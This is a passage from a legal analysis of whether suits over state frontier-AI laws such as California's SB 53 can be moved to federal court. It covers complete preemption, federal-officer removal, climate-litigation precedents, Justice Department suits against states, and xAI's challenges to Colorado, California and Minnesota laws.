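The Supreme Court took a similarly literal approach to the Class Action Fairness Act, which lets defendants remove some large group lawsuits. In *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics Corp.* (2014), Mississippi sued makers of LCD screens over inflated prices, seeking restitution for its citizens' purchases as well as its own. The act covers "mass actions" with at least 100 plaintiffs. The Court held that the state was the only plaintiff, so the case went back to state court.

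### Complete preemption

Complete preemption applies only if Congress has created an exclusive federal cause of action to replace the state one. Courts then treat the plaintiff's state-law claim as a federal claim, so the defendant can remove it. Despite the doctrine's name, a federal law that leaves no room for state law is not enough by itself.

In *State of Minnesota v. American Petroleum Institute* (2023), Judge Kobes wrote for the Eighth Circuit that the Supreme Court had applied complete preemption to only three federal statutes.

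- **Labour contracts.** In *Avco Corp. v. Aero Lodge No. 735* (1968), an employer sued in a Tennessee court to enforce a union's promise not to strike. Section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act already provided a federal action for breach of such agreements.
- **Employee benefits.** In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Taylor* (1987), a General Motors employee sued in Michigan for disability benefits. Section 502(a) of ERISA lets people in a benefit plan sue for what the plan owes them.
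- **Interest charged by national banks.** In *Beneficial National Bank v. Anderson* (2003), 26 borrowers in Alabama complained of excessive interest on loans against their tax refunds. The National Bank Act sets the limits and provides its own remedy for breaking them.

Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented in *Beneficial*. He argued that if federal law has displaced a state claim, the state court should dismiss it. He saw no reason to convert it into a federal claim the plaintiff had not made and then remove it to federal court, which he called a "federalize-and-remove" dance. Ryan, in *No Welcome Mat, No Problem?*, an article on federal-question jurisdiction, agrees that the exception is odd. Scalia's argument is more logical, but the majority's rule is the law.

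The Supreme Court's test for ERISA cases in *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004) also shows what a developer would have to prove. Two patients had sued their health insurers under a Texas statute for refusing to cover treatment. The Court held that ERISA completely preempts a claim if the plaintiff could have brought it under § 502(a) and the defendant's conduct violated no independent legal duty. Both patients could have sued under ERISA for the benefits, and the insurers had no duty to cover the treatment apart from the benefit plans.

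A suit under SB 53 fails both parts of an equivalent test. No federal statute lets the California attorney general sue a developer over a missing transparency report, and the duty to publish one comes from California law. Kobes applied "an exceptionally strong presumption" against complete preemption where no federal cause of action replaces the state one. He also rejected the oil companies' argument from federal common law, because judge-made rules do not show that Congress intended to displace anything.

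Even a federal statute that barred every state from regulating frontier models would not by itself let the developer remove the case to federal court. The developer would have an excellent preemption defence, but a state judge would decide it unless the statute also replaced the attorney general's claim with a federal one.

### A federal issue inside the state's claim

State law sometimes makes a federal question part of the plaintiff's own case, as in *Smith*, the dispute about federal bonds. The leading modern example is *Grable & Sons Metal Products v. Darue Engineering* (2005). The Internal Revenue Service had seized Grable's land over unpaid tax and sold it to Darue. Grable sued Darue in a Michigan court to get the land back, arguing that the agency had sent notice of the seizure by post when federal law required personal delivery. Michigan law created the claim, but Grable could win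 only if the notice was defective under federal law. The Supreme Court let Darue remove the case to federal court.

In *Gunn v. Minton* (2013), the Court restated the test as four conditions. The claim must necessarily raise a federal issue, the parties must actually dispute that issue, the issue must be substantial, and a federal court must be able to decide it without upsetting the division of work Congress has set between federal and state courts.

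Vernon Minton lost a patent case and then sued his lawyers in a Texas court for raising an argument too late. To win, he had to show that the argument would have saved his patent, which was a disputed question of federal law. The Court still found no federal jurisdiction because the question was not substantial, meaning important to the federal system as a whole. A ruling on how an old patent case would have ended had little importance beyond Minton and his lawyers. States also have a strong interest in policing the lawyers they license.

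An ordinary SB 53 penalty suit fails the first condition. As Kobes explained, the defendant has to identify an element of the state's claim that requires proof under federal law. The oil companies in Minnesota's case could list federal interests that the suit might affect, such as affordable energy, but they could not identify such an element. A developer could likewise say that SB 53 affects national security or competition with China. Those concerns might support a preemption defence, but the attorney general does not have to prove anything about them.

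A developer that has opted into a designated federal standard for incident reporting has a better argument for removal, because the attorney general would have to prove a breach of that standard. Suppose the standard requires a report within 72 hours of "confirming" a loss of control, and the parties disagree about whether an automated alert counts as confirmation. The claim would necessarily raise a disputed federal issue, which might also be substantial if the answer would govern every developer using the standard. If the parties disagreed only about when the alert went off, the issue would not be substantial.

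The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. In *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. Thompson* (1986), two families sued a drug maker in an Ohio court and relied partly on a breach of federal labelling rules to prove negligence. The Supreme Court found no federal jurisdiction, because Congress had given private parties no right to sue over those rules. In *Grable* the Court said that the lack of such a right is not always decisive. But it stressed that many state claims borrow federal standards, and that accepting them all would move a great deal of ordinary litigation into federal court. *Grable* posed no such risk, because few title disputes depend on federal tax notices.

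There would also be few suits under a frontier statute, which helps the developer. But the state would have chosen to borrow the federal standard, as in *Moore*. A remand looks more likely, though the developer would probably have a reasonable enough basis for removal to avoid paying fees.

### Work for the federal government

Federal-officer removal under § 1442 is different because it can rest on a federal defence. It began with an 1833 law that Congress passed after South Carolina started prosecuting federal customs officials for doing their jobs. The statute now also covers private parties "acting under" a federal officer. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chevron USA Inc. v. Plaquemines Parish* (2026) lists three requirements such a party must meet.

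1. It must have been acting under a federal officer or agency.
2. The suit must be "for or relating to" an act it did in that role.
3. It must have a colourable federal defence, meaning one that is at least plausible.

Preemption can meet the third requirement. The Third Circuit accepted a preemption defence in 2015, when opponents in Pennsylvania tried to disqualify federally funded defence lawyers from state criminal cases. A developer that meets the other two requirements could therefore have a federal judge hear its preemption argument even if the state sued first.

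To act under a federal officer, a company must help the government carry out its own work. In *Watson v. Philip Morris Companies* (2007), a cigarette maker relied on close federal supervision of its tar and nicotine tests, but the Supreme Court held that obeying federal rules is not enough. A developer would have a strong claim if it built a model for the military under contract, but not if it merely sent safety results to a federal agency because a rule required it.

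*Plaquemines Parish* concerned the second requirement. In 2013 several Louisiana parishes filed 42 suits against oil companies under a state coastal law. One accused Chevron of drilling for oil in harmful ways during the Second World War, when its predecessor was also refining aviation fuel for the military. The Fifth Circuit sent the case back to state court because the refining contract did not specify how Chevron should get its crude oil.

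The Supreme Court set that ruling aside on 17 April 2026. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that the connection can be indirect, but not "tenuous, remote, or peripheral", and that the government need not have ordered the conduct at issue. Chevron had turned much of the crude oil into its own aviation fuel, and officials had listed the oil field as essential to the war. The challenged drilling methods had also raised output or saved time and steel.

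Justice Jackson agreed with the result but would have required the federal work to be a cause of the conduct. In her view, Congress added the words "or relating to" in 2011 only to make clear that officials could remove demands for evidence made before a lawsuit. Justice Alito took no part. The Court did not decide whether Chevron met the other two requirements. In May, in *Plaquemines Parish versus BP America Production Company* (2026), the Fifth Circuit returned the cases to the trial courts.

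AI developers will probably compare a general-purpose model to Chevron's crude oil. If a company adapts one base model for both the public and the military, it can argue that a suit about the base model relates to its military work. The strength of that argument should depend on what the state is suing over. If a model fails during classified testing, the Defense Department tells the developer to keep the failure secret, and the attorney general sues the developer for not reporting it, the suit plainly relates to the federal work. A suit over a missing transparency report for a public chatbot probably does not, even if soldiers use a version of the same model.

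The Seventh Circuit has a useful test for intermediate cases. In *City of Chicago v. BP P.L.C., et al*, a climate suit decided three months after *Plaquemines Parish*, Judge Taibleson (2026) asked whether the companies' federal work would suffer if a court ordered them to stop the conduct at issue. The companies admitted that it would not, since they could supply the military without misleading consumers. An order to publish a risk summary for a public model would rarely interrupt a defence contract either.

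A state can also draft its complaint to avoid § 1442. Chicago disclaimed damages from specialised fuels that the companies supplied for national defence, and Taibleson relied partly on that disclaimer. An attorney general could similarly limit an SB 53 suit to models released to the public. If the state later widened its case, the developer could try to remove it again, because a failed removal does not rule out another one on new facts.

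Since the 2011 changes, section 1442 has also covered court proceedings to enforce a subpoena, so a developer with federal contracts might be able to remove a dispute over an attorney general's demand for documents before any penalty suit begins.

### What happened to the oil companies

Connecticut's suit against Exxon is the closest precedent for a case under a state frontier-AI statute. The attorney general sued in state court in September 2020 under a single state consumer-protection statute. He accused Exxon of misleading consumers about climate change and asked for penalties of $5,000 for each wilful violation, among other remedies. Exxon removed the case to federal court, arguing that federal common law on cross-border pollution governed it.

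The Second Circuit sent the case back to state court in September 2023. It recognised only three situations in which a state-law claim can arise under federal law: a federal statute expressly allows removal, federal law completely preempts the claim, or the claim necessarily turns on a federal question. Exxon wanted a broader exception for complaints whose "real nature" is federal. The court refused because that would let a defendant replace the state's claim with one the state had not made.

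All nine federal appeals courts that have ruled on removal in climate suits of this kind have rejected it. Taibleson listed the First, Second, Third, Fourth, Eighth, Ninth, Tenth and D.C. Circuits, then added the Seventh. The eight earlier courts also rejected the companies' federal-question arguments, but the companies in Chicago's case relied only on § 1442.

The courts gave much the same reasons: a state can prove deception without proving anything about federal law, no federal claim replaces the state one, and supplying fuel to the military has too little to do with misleading consumers. In *Plaquemines Parish*, the Supreme Court used the D.C. Circuit's climate case as an example of a suit too remote from federal work, and also cited the Eighth Circuit's ruling.

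An AI developer would have a weaker case for federal-question jurisdiction than the oil companies did. They could cite a long line of decisions applying federal common law to interstate pollution, and no similar body of law covers AI risk. A developer might do better under § 1442, because its government contracts could involve the same models and years as the state's complaint, while some of the oil companies had to rely on fuel they sold in the 1940s.

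The oil companies were hoping for a result like *City of New York v. Chevron Corp.* (2021). New York City had chosen to sue several of them in federal court, and the Second Circuit held that federal common law displaced the city's nuisance claims. The argument succeeded there as a defence, but two years later it failed as a ground for moving Connecticut's suit to federal court.

Judge Stras of the Eighth Circuit agreed that precedent required a remand, but wrote separately that Minnesota's suit ought to arise under federal law, according to the Climate Litigation Database. In his view, the complaint "all but dares the companies to raise a federal-preemption defense", which everyone knew would be the main issue. This is an old objection to *Mottley*, and *Caterpillar* does not allow lower-court judges to act on it.

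The removals delayed the cases even though they failed. Minnesota's case was removed in July 2020, and three and a half years passed before the Supreme Court declined to hear *American Petroleum Institute v. Minnesota* in January 2024. Judge Caproni noted in *NYC Remand Decision* that New York City's later suit over false advertising sat in federal court for about two years while Exxon appealed in Connecticut's case.

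Removal does not always delay the state case. Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon and Suncor in 2018, and the fight over removal lasted until 2023, as Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies' Appeal* (2026) recounts. The federal courts refused to put the remand on hold, so the state case went ahead during the appeals. The Fourth Circuit, however, later held in *City of Martinsville v. Express Scripts* (2025) that an appeal under § 1442 automatically pauses the remand.

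Boulder's case is now before the Supreme Court, which agreed in *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026) to decide whether federal law preempts state-law claims over the effects of global emissions. The Court also told the parties to argue whether it has jurisdiction. It can normally review only final state-court judgments, and Boulder's case has not yet gone to trial.

Eight justices heard nearly two hours of argument on 5 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* (2026). Several doubted the companies' broadest constitutional theory, and justices as ideologically different as Thomas and Jackson raised the jurisdictional problem. In Drugmand's *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (2026), one law professor said the Court might plausibly dismiss the case or split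 four to four. A tie would leave the Colorado court's ruling for Boulder in place without setting a national precedent. The Court had not decided the case as of early December 2026.

The removal rulings should stand whatever the Court decides about preemption. If the companies win outright, state judges will have to dismiss many similar suits, but preemption will still be only a defence.

### Suits by employees and campaign groups

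A private plaintiff who sues under state law can usually stay in state court too, though diversity matters more because people and companies, unlike a state, count as citizens of a state. Suppose an engineer moves to Nevada and sues her former employer, a San Francisco developer, in a California court for retaliation. She and the company are citizens of different states, but § 1441(b) prevents a defendant from removing a case on diversity alone when it is sued in its home state.

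If the engineer belonged to a union, the developer might argue complete preemption under *Avco*. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Lingle v. Norge Division of Magic Chef* (1988). A worker covered by a union contract said her employer had fired her for claiming compensation for an injury, and the Court held that her retaliation claim under Illinois law did not depend on the contract.

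In November 2026 Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. The four nonprofits want to stop the companies from developing advanced systems that spread the means to make bioweapons and carry out cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) describes the aim as a freeze on models.

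If campaigners bring a suit like this in a California court and rely only on state law, the companies cannot remove it by arguing that AI safety is a federal matter. Diversity jurisdiction would not help either, because Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, have their headquarters in California. Federal contracts might support removal under § 1442, but the companies would have to show that the suit was closely related to their government work, and a demand to halt all advanced development covers far more than that work. They could fairly answer Taibleson's question by saying that a general freeze would interrupt their federal projects, which would give them a better argument than the oil companies had.

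If an attorney general included a federal claim in an SB 53 suit, the developer could remove the case to federal court, but the attorney general could get it sent back by dropping that claim. In *Royal Canin U.S.A., Inc. v. Wullschleger* (2025), a Missouri woman had sued a pet-food company over dog food sold only on prescription. Her complaint relied partly on federal law, so the company removed the case. She then deleted the federal claims. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the federal court had lost its power over the remaining state claims and had to return the case to state court.

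### Do defendants win more often in federal court?

Defendants try to remove cases partly because they expect to do better before a federal judge. A figure that lawyers often quote seems to support that expectation. Mulligan's *You Can't Go Holmes Again* (2012) cites a 1998 study by Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg as finding that removal reduced plaintiffs' likelihood of winning from 53% to 33%.

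The gap is large, but it does not prove that moving a case changes its result. Defendants may choose to remove the cases they already expect to win. Companies that can afford a fight over jurisdiction can also afford good lawyers in either court. A win rate based on judgments also leaves out settlements, and removal may change which cases settle. Researchers can adjust for facts in court records, such as the type of claim, but the records do not show how strong the evidence was.

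Federal court may still make some difference. It has different judges and procedures and draws jurors from a wider area, and a plaintiff who chose state court presumably had a reason. But the study is almost three decades old and covers civil litigation in general, which includes few penalty suits by state attorneys general. A preemption dispute under SB 53 would also depend mainly on a question of law, so juries would matter little. Oil companies that failed to keep their cases in federal court have still won dismissals from state trial judges in Maryland and New York, according to Columbia Law School.

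## When the United States sues, and the AI cases filed so far

The federal government can also challenge a state AI law in federal court, and it does not have to satisfy the well-pleaded complaint rule to do so. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1345, federal trial courts can hear any civil suit the United States brings, unless another act of Congress provides otherwise. For example, a federal court could hear the government's suit against a supplier for breach of contract even if the parties disagreed only about state law.

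A suit by the federal government therefore avoids several difficulties a developer faces. If the government asked only for a declaration that federal law preempts SB 53, the judge would not have to imagine the coercive suit that someone could have brought instead. The government can also sue California itself, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Texas* (1892) that a state has no immunity when the United States sues it.

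But section 1345 does not give the government a cause of action. In a civil-rights complaint filed in January 2025, the Justice Department (2025) cited §§ 1331 and 1345 for jurisdiction and, separately, three other statutes that authorised it to sue. No statute gives the government a general power to sue over state AI laws.

### The government's right to sue a state

Without a statute, the government would have to rely on a judge-made right to sue, which goes back to *In re Debs* (1895). In 1894 railway workers refused to handle trains carrying Pullman sleeping cars, and rail traffic through Chicago largely stopped. The government got an injunction from a federal court, and the union's president, Eugene Debs, went to jail for disobeying it. He argued that the court had lacked the power to issue it. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the government had a property interest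 in the mail on the trains and a duty to keep interstate commerce moving, and could ask its own courts for help with both. The justices added that the government could not sue just to take sides in a purely private quarrel.

Debs was a private citizen, but the Court later applied the same idea to a public body in *Sanitary District of Chicago v. United States* (1925). An agency created by Illinois was drawing more water from Lake Michigan than the War Department allowed. Justice Holmes wrote that the attorney general needed no statute to sue. In *Arizona v. United States*, the immigration case, the federal government sued a state directly, arguing preemption, and the justices went straight to the merits.

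The federal government's right to sue has limits. In *United States v. Solomon* (1977) and *United States v. Mattson* (1979), two federal appeals courts refused to let it sue Maryland and Montana officials over the treatment of disabled people in state institutions. Both courts reasoned that the constitutional rights at issue belonged to the residents and that Congress had not authorised the attorney general to enforce them. Congress granted that authority in 1980, in one of the statutes the Justice Department cited in its January 2025 complaint.

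The Supreme Court could have clarified the limits in 2021, when the United States sued Texas over the abortion law at issue in *Whole Woman's Health*. A trial judge relied on *Debs* to let the suit proceed and blocked the law. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the United States could bring such a suit and heard argument, but then dismissed the case without answering the question.

The government's claim to a right to sue over a state frontier-AI law depends on its legal theory, and is strongest on preemption because the government has an obvious interest in the supremacy of its own laws. When it sued New York and Vermont in May 2025 over laws that charge fossil-fuel companies for climate damage, it argued that the Clean Air Act preempted those laws. There is no comparable federal statute on AI, so the government might establish its right to sue and then lose for the same reason a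 developer would.

A First Amendment theory is a stronger legal argument, but the right not to speak belongs to the developers, which puts the government close to where it was in *Solomon*. Section 1983 does not help the government because it provides a remedy for the person whose rights the state has violated.

The Commerce Clause falls somewhere in between. *Debs* was about interstate commerce, but the strikers had physically stopped the trains. A duty to publish a safety framework does not stop anyone from releasing a model. It would also be a little odd for the executive branch to invoke the dormant Commerce Clause after Congress has repeatedly considered preempting state AI laws and declined.

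Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, expects the Justice Department to face greater challenges in AI cases it brings on its own than in those where a private company has already sued. That seems right, because a developer that must obey the statute has an obvious injury and can use § 1983 for its constitutional claims. The government can therefore avoid the hardest questions about *Debs* by joining the developer's suit.

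The department has sued states directly in other fields, though. In July 2026 it sued Virginia and California over their firearms laws, according to CBS News' *Justice Department sues Virginia, California over gun laws*. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche described the right at stake as one "belonging to all Americans".

### The AI Litigation Task Force

On 9 January 2026 a one-page memorandum from the attorney general to all Justice Department staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), created the task force that Executive Order 14365 had called for. The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. The attorney general or a delegate chairs it, and its members come from the department's senior offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division. It consults White House advisers about which laws to challenge.

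The memorandum lists three grounds for suing, copied from the executive order: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that it is "preempted by existing Federal regulations", or that it is otherwise unlawful. It does not name any state law. An internal instruction like this cannot give the government a cause of action.

It is unclear what the task force has done since. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, which would have given the task force its targets, but according to Jung the list had not appeared by late June. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. Jung credits the task force with that intervention, but the Justice Department (2026) did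 not mention the task force in its announcement and did not immediately answer when Axios asked whether it was involved. One of the two officials quoted in the announcement runs the Civil Rights Division, which is not among the members listed in the memorandum, although the attorney general can add others.

The department formed a second AI task force in November 2026. According to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, it coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, which is a different job from challenging state laws.

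### xAI's suit against Colorado

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court in Colorado on 9 April 2026. It challenged SB24-205, a 2024 state law due to take effect on 30 June. The law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a mortgage, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers also had to disclose discrimination risks to their customers, the public and the attorney general.

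xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) closely follows the pattern of an *Ex parte Young* suit. It names only Weiser, in his official capacity, because he alone could enforce the law. The company faced penalties of $20,000 per violation, and the complaint alleges that he had not disclaimed seeking them. It seeks both a declaration and an injunction. It cites § 1331 and § 1343(a), which covers civil-rights suits against people who act under state law, for jurisdiction and relies on § 1983 for the right to relief.

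xAI made four kinds of constitutional argument, and preemption was not among them. Only some of the four would carry over to a frontier statute.

| Claim | xAI's argument against Colorado | Against a frontier statute |
|---|---|---|
| First Amendment | The law makes xAI alter Grok's output to suit the state's views, and compels disclosures about discrimination | The argument about disclosures carries over, but the one about output mostly does not |
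| Commerce Clause | The law applies wherever an AI system affects a Colorado resident, although xAI has no office in the state | Weak for xAI against California, where it has its headquarters |
| Vagueness | Terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" are unclear | Harder, because the main thresholds are numbers, though "catastrophic risk" leaves room for argument |
| Equal Protection | The law exempts discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination | No similar exemption exists |

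Jurisdiction is easy to establish under the four steps used for the Mottleys. xAI could not win without proving that the Colorado law violated the Constitution, so the federal questions were part of its own claim. The suit also passes the Holmes test because § 1983, a federal law, creates a cause of action.

The United States asked to join xAI's lawsuit on 24 April, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. He relied on a section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, 42 U.S.C. § 2000h-2, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. That section lets the government intervene in an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. xAI had made an equal protection claim, the acting attorney general had signed the certificate, and Weiser did not object.

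The government's own complaint had two counts, both under the Equal Protection Clause, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains. The first alleged that Colorado compelled discrimination, because a developer that could be liable for statistical differences between groups in its system's results would have to adjust the system with race and sex in mind. The second alleged that the exemption for increasing diversity authorised discrimination. The government did not argue preemption or interstate commerce, the two specific grounds in the January memorandum.

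Section 2000h-2 was probably a major reason for the choice. Administrations of both parties have used that law. The Justice Department (2022) relied on it under President Biden to oppose Alabama's ban on gender-affirming care for minors, citing §§ 1331 and 1345 for jurisdiction. The department's *United States’ Motion to Intervene* (2025) raised equal protection again, this time against a Washington state law that would make priests disclose what they hear in confession.

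§ 2000h-2 covers only claims of unequal treatment because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and the frontier statutes draw no such distinctions. If a developer sued over SB 53, the United States could not use this section to intervene as of right. It could ask the judge for permission to intervene, which the judge could refuse, or it could file a brief without becoming a party.

### A stay the parties agreed to

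Accounts differ on what happened next. Jung writes that the task force "won its first legal challenge" and that the court "fully blocked enforcement" three days after Colorado agreed to a pause. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes an order that followed a joint request from xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser.

Bloomberg Government's account is closer to the order itself. Chung's *Minute Order* (2026), dated 27 April, granted the parties' joint motion because a pause would save them money, save the court effort and harm nobody. Magistrate Judge Chung made no finding about whether the Colorado law was constitutional or whether xAI was likely to win. A judge would have had to make such a finding before granting a contested preliminary injunction.

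The order does bind Weiser, so Jung is right that it stopped enforcement. Weiser may not begin an investigation or a penalty case over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's future request for a preliminary injunction. This might protect violators better than an ordinary injunction, because it rules out the later penalties that *Edgar v. MITE* left possible. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to xAI.

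Weiser gave up little by agreeing. He did not plan to enforce the law until he had written rules under it, or to write those rules until the legislature had finished its session, according to the joint motion quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. If he had contested the case, he might have argued that the threat of enforcement was not yet definite enough.

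The legislature then removed most of the original dispute. Jung reported in June that lawmakers had advanced a bill replacing the law with a narrower one and that the governor was likely to sign it. By 13 July the 2024 law was "already repealed", according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The case remains open because Chung's order also covers replacement legislation. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado finishes its new rules to ask for a preliminary injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. The docket showed no such request in mid-November 2026. A court may never rule on the claims against the original law. xAI also asked for attorney's fees, but an agreed pause probably would not entitle it to them.

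### California's training-data law

The Colorado case was xAI's second against a state AI law. In December 2025, xAI had sued California's attorney general in federal court over AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. Of the cases filed so far, the California case is the most similar to a challenge to SB 53, since both laws make AI companies publish information about their own work.

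xAI again relied on the Constitution and not on preemption. It argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague, and took its trade secrets without compensation in violation of the Fifth Amendment. The last theory would be harder to use against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

The trial judge refused a preliminary injunction. Unlike most remand orders, such a refusal can be appealed immediately, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case was pending at the end of April 2026, according to Cooper and colleagues. The appeal matters for SB 53 because any ruling on how far a state can compel an AI developer to disclose information would bind the federal trial judges in California who would hear a challenge to that law.

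### Minnesota and the cost of waiting

xAI filed a third suit on 27 July 2026, against Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison. Minnesota had banned tools that use AI to "nudify" pictures of people, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI argued that the ban violated the First Amendment. It applied whether or not a company knew what its users were doing, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, recounts.

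The governor signed the law in early May, but the company did not sue until five days before the law took effect. In his *Order* (2026) of 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused emergency relief, reasoning that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited nearly three months. He denied a preliminary injunction on 4 September, partly for the same reason. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the ruling as finding that the public interest also favoured the state "steeply". Four weeks later, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Courts sometimes grant temporary blocks just to preserve the situation while they consider an appeal, so that order is weak evidence about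 who will win.

The Justice Department played a smaller role here than in Colorado, filing only a statement of interest, a brief that lets the government give its views without becoming a party. According to Constantin, the department took no position on the injunction but argued that the ban went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. Neither argument establishes preemption, because states may generally go further than federal law unless Congress has prevented it, and harm to an industry is a policy objection.

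### Where preemption has come up

Plaintiffs have raised preemption in lawsuits over election deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of candidates). X Corp., Musk's social-media company, sued Ellison in April 2025 over a Minnesota law against them. The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025) lists among the claims the First Amendment, vagueness, Minnesota's own constitution, and Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what users post. The state constitutional claim had little chance, because under *Pennhurst* a federal court cannot enforce a state's constitution against a state official. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed the Section 230 claim later that year without deciding the First Amendment one.

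In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez held in August 2025 that Section 230 preempted a California statute requiring large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. That statute regulated how platforms handled other people's posts, so the ruling would do little to help a developer challenge SB 53.

Constitutional claims brought the suits against Colorado and California's AB 2013 into federal court, so xAI did not need *Shaw* or any other authority on preemption. A developer challenging a frontier statute today would probably plead its case the same way. If it added a weak preemption claim and lost it early, the First Amendment claim would keep the suit in federal court.

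As of early December 2026, no developer, trade group or federal agency appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on 1 January 2027, nine months after New York's governor signed the current text and about six months after Illinois enacted its law. A company that sought an emergency order against either act now would have waited longer than xAI did in Minnesota, but it could still bring a timely challenge to the Illinois audit duty, which begins in 2028.

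## Whether the Mims test changes the answer

The Holmes test depends only on which law creates the cause of action. The U.S. Supreme Court used a longer formula in *Mims v. Arrow Financial Services, LLC* (2012), holding that § 1331 covers a claim if federal law "creates a private right of action and furnishes the substantive rules of ...".

The Mims test describes one kind of claim that qualifies under § 1331, and other kinds qualify too. A state defending its frontier statute might argue that a developer's suit for an injunction fails the test. The suit rests on a judge-made remedy, which may not be a "private right of action", and a federal law that merely displaces state law may not supply "rules of decision". Even if the suit fails the test for these reasons, it could still qualify as another kind of claim.

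### A suit over robocalls

Marcus Mims, who lived in Florida, alleged that Arrow, a debt-collection agency, had called his mobile phone about a dozen times without his consent, using an automatic dialler or a recorded voice. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans such calls. The person called can claim $500 for each one, and a judge can triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly. Mims sued in a federal court in Florida for $1,500 a call, or roughly $18,000. That was above the $5,000 limit of Florida's small-claims courts but far below the minimum for diversity jurisdiction, so he needed § 1331 to stay in federal court.

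The clause that gave Mims the right to sue allows a private person to bring a claim "in an appropriate court of that State" if the state's laws and court rules permit. Six federal appeals courts had concluded from this wording that Congress meant private suits to go only to state courts, and two had disagreed. The trial judge followed the majority view and dismissed the case, and the Eleventh Circuit affirmed.

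Justice Ginsburg, writing for a unanimous Court, reversed. The clause provides that people "may" sue in state court but does not limit them to it. Elsewhere in the same act, Congress gave the federal courts "exclusive jurisdiction" over robocall suits by state attorneys general, so it knew how to reserve cases for one court system. Arrow relied on a speech by the bill's sponsor, Senator Hollings, who hoped consumers could sue in small-claims courts without lawyers. Ginsburg replied that one senator's views do not control a statute's meaning, and that Hollings had not mentioned federal courts.

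Arrow also predicted a flood of $500 claims, but the U.S. Supreme Court doubted that many people would pay a $350 filing fee to bring one. Database searches had found 65 robocall cases that defendants had removed to federal court in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin since 2005, all of them class actions.

### What the parties disagreed about

Arrow accepted that the claim arose under federal law but argued that the 1991 act, being later and more specific, had taken private robocall suits out of § 1331. The Court answered that once a claim meets the formula, jurisdiction remains unless Congress withdraws it "expressly or by fair implication". The Social Security Act, for example, withdraws it expressly by forbidding anyone to bring a claim for benefits under § 1331.

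*Mims* therefore does not concern defences. Arrow was not raising a federal defence to a state-law claim, and the opinion does not cite or revise *Mottley* or *Caterpillar*. The Court also did not have to decide the minimum amount of federal law a claim must involve to support federal jurisdiction, because both sides agreed that this claim involved ample federal law.

Ginsburg used the word "private" to distinguish between two kinds of suit under the same act. Mims sued under a clause that Congress headed "Private right of action", and the act also lets state attorneys general sue. It would be strange to infer from that word that § 1331 excludes public plaintiffs who sue under federal law.

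### The mining case behind the second half

The second half of the formula probably comes from *Shoshone Mining*, the dispute between rival claimants to a mine and a rare case in which the Holmes test would have given the wrong answer. Congress had authorised the lawsuit, but the outcome might depend on local miners' customs, a state statute, or only the facts.

In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished *Shoshone* from the robocall case because the 1991 act had created the claim and, "critically", the act and its regulations also supplied the law for deciding it. On this reading, the Court mentioned "rules of decision" to show that a known exception did not apply, not to add a requirement for other claims.

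### Mulligan's argument for a new test

Lumen Mulligan, whose criticism of the Holmes test came up earlier, thinks *Mims* did much more. Mulligan starts by distinguishing a cause of action from a right, meaning a clear and binding obligation the defendant owes the plaintiff. One can exist without the other. For example, Congress might forbid a company to do something to its customers but let only a federal agency sue over it.

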